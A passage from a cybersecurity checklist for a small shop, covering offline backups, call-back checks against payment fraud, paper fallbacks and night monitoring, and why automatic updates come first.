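3. Copy the orders, stock list and website to a drive that stays unplugged between backups, and try restoring from it once.
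4. Call back, on a known number, anyone who asks for a password or announces new bank details.
5. Print the telephone numbers of the web host, bank and insurer, and keep a paper order book and a card reader with its own mobile connection.
6. Spend any remaining money on a monitoring service that somebody answers at night.

Updates come first because more retail breaches in Verizon's data began with exploited vulnerabilities than with stolen credentials or phishing. If another company hosts and updates the shop's website, that company already does most of this work, and the owner should start with the logins. Automatic updates will occasionally break something in peak season, but for a shop where nobody has time to judge each patch, that is a smaller risk than delaying every update until January.
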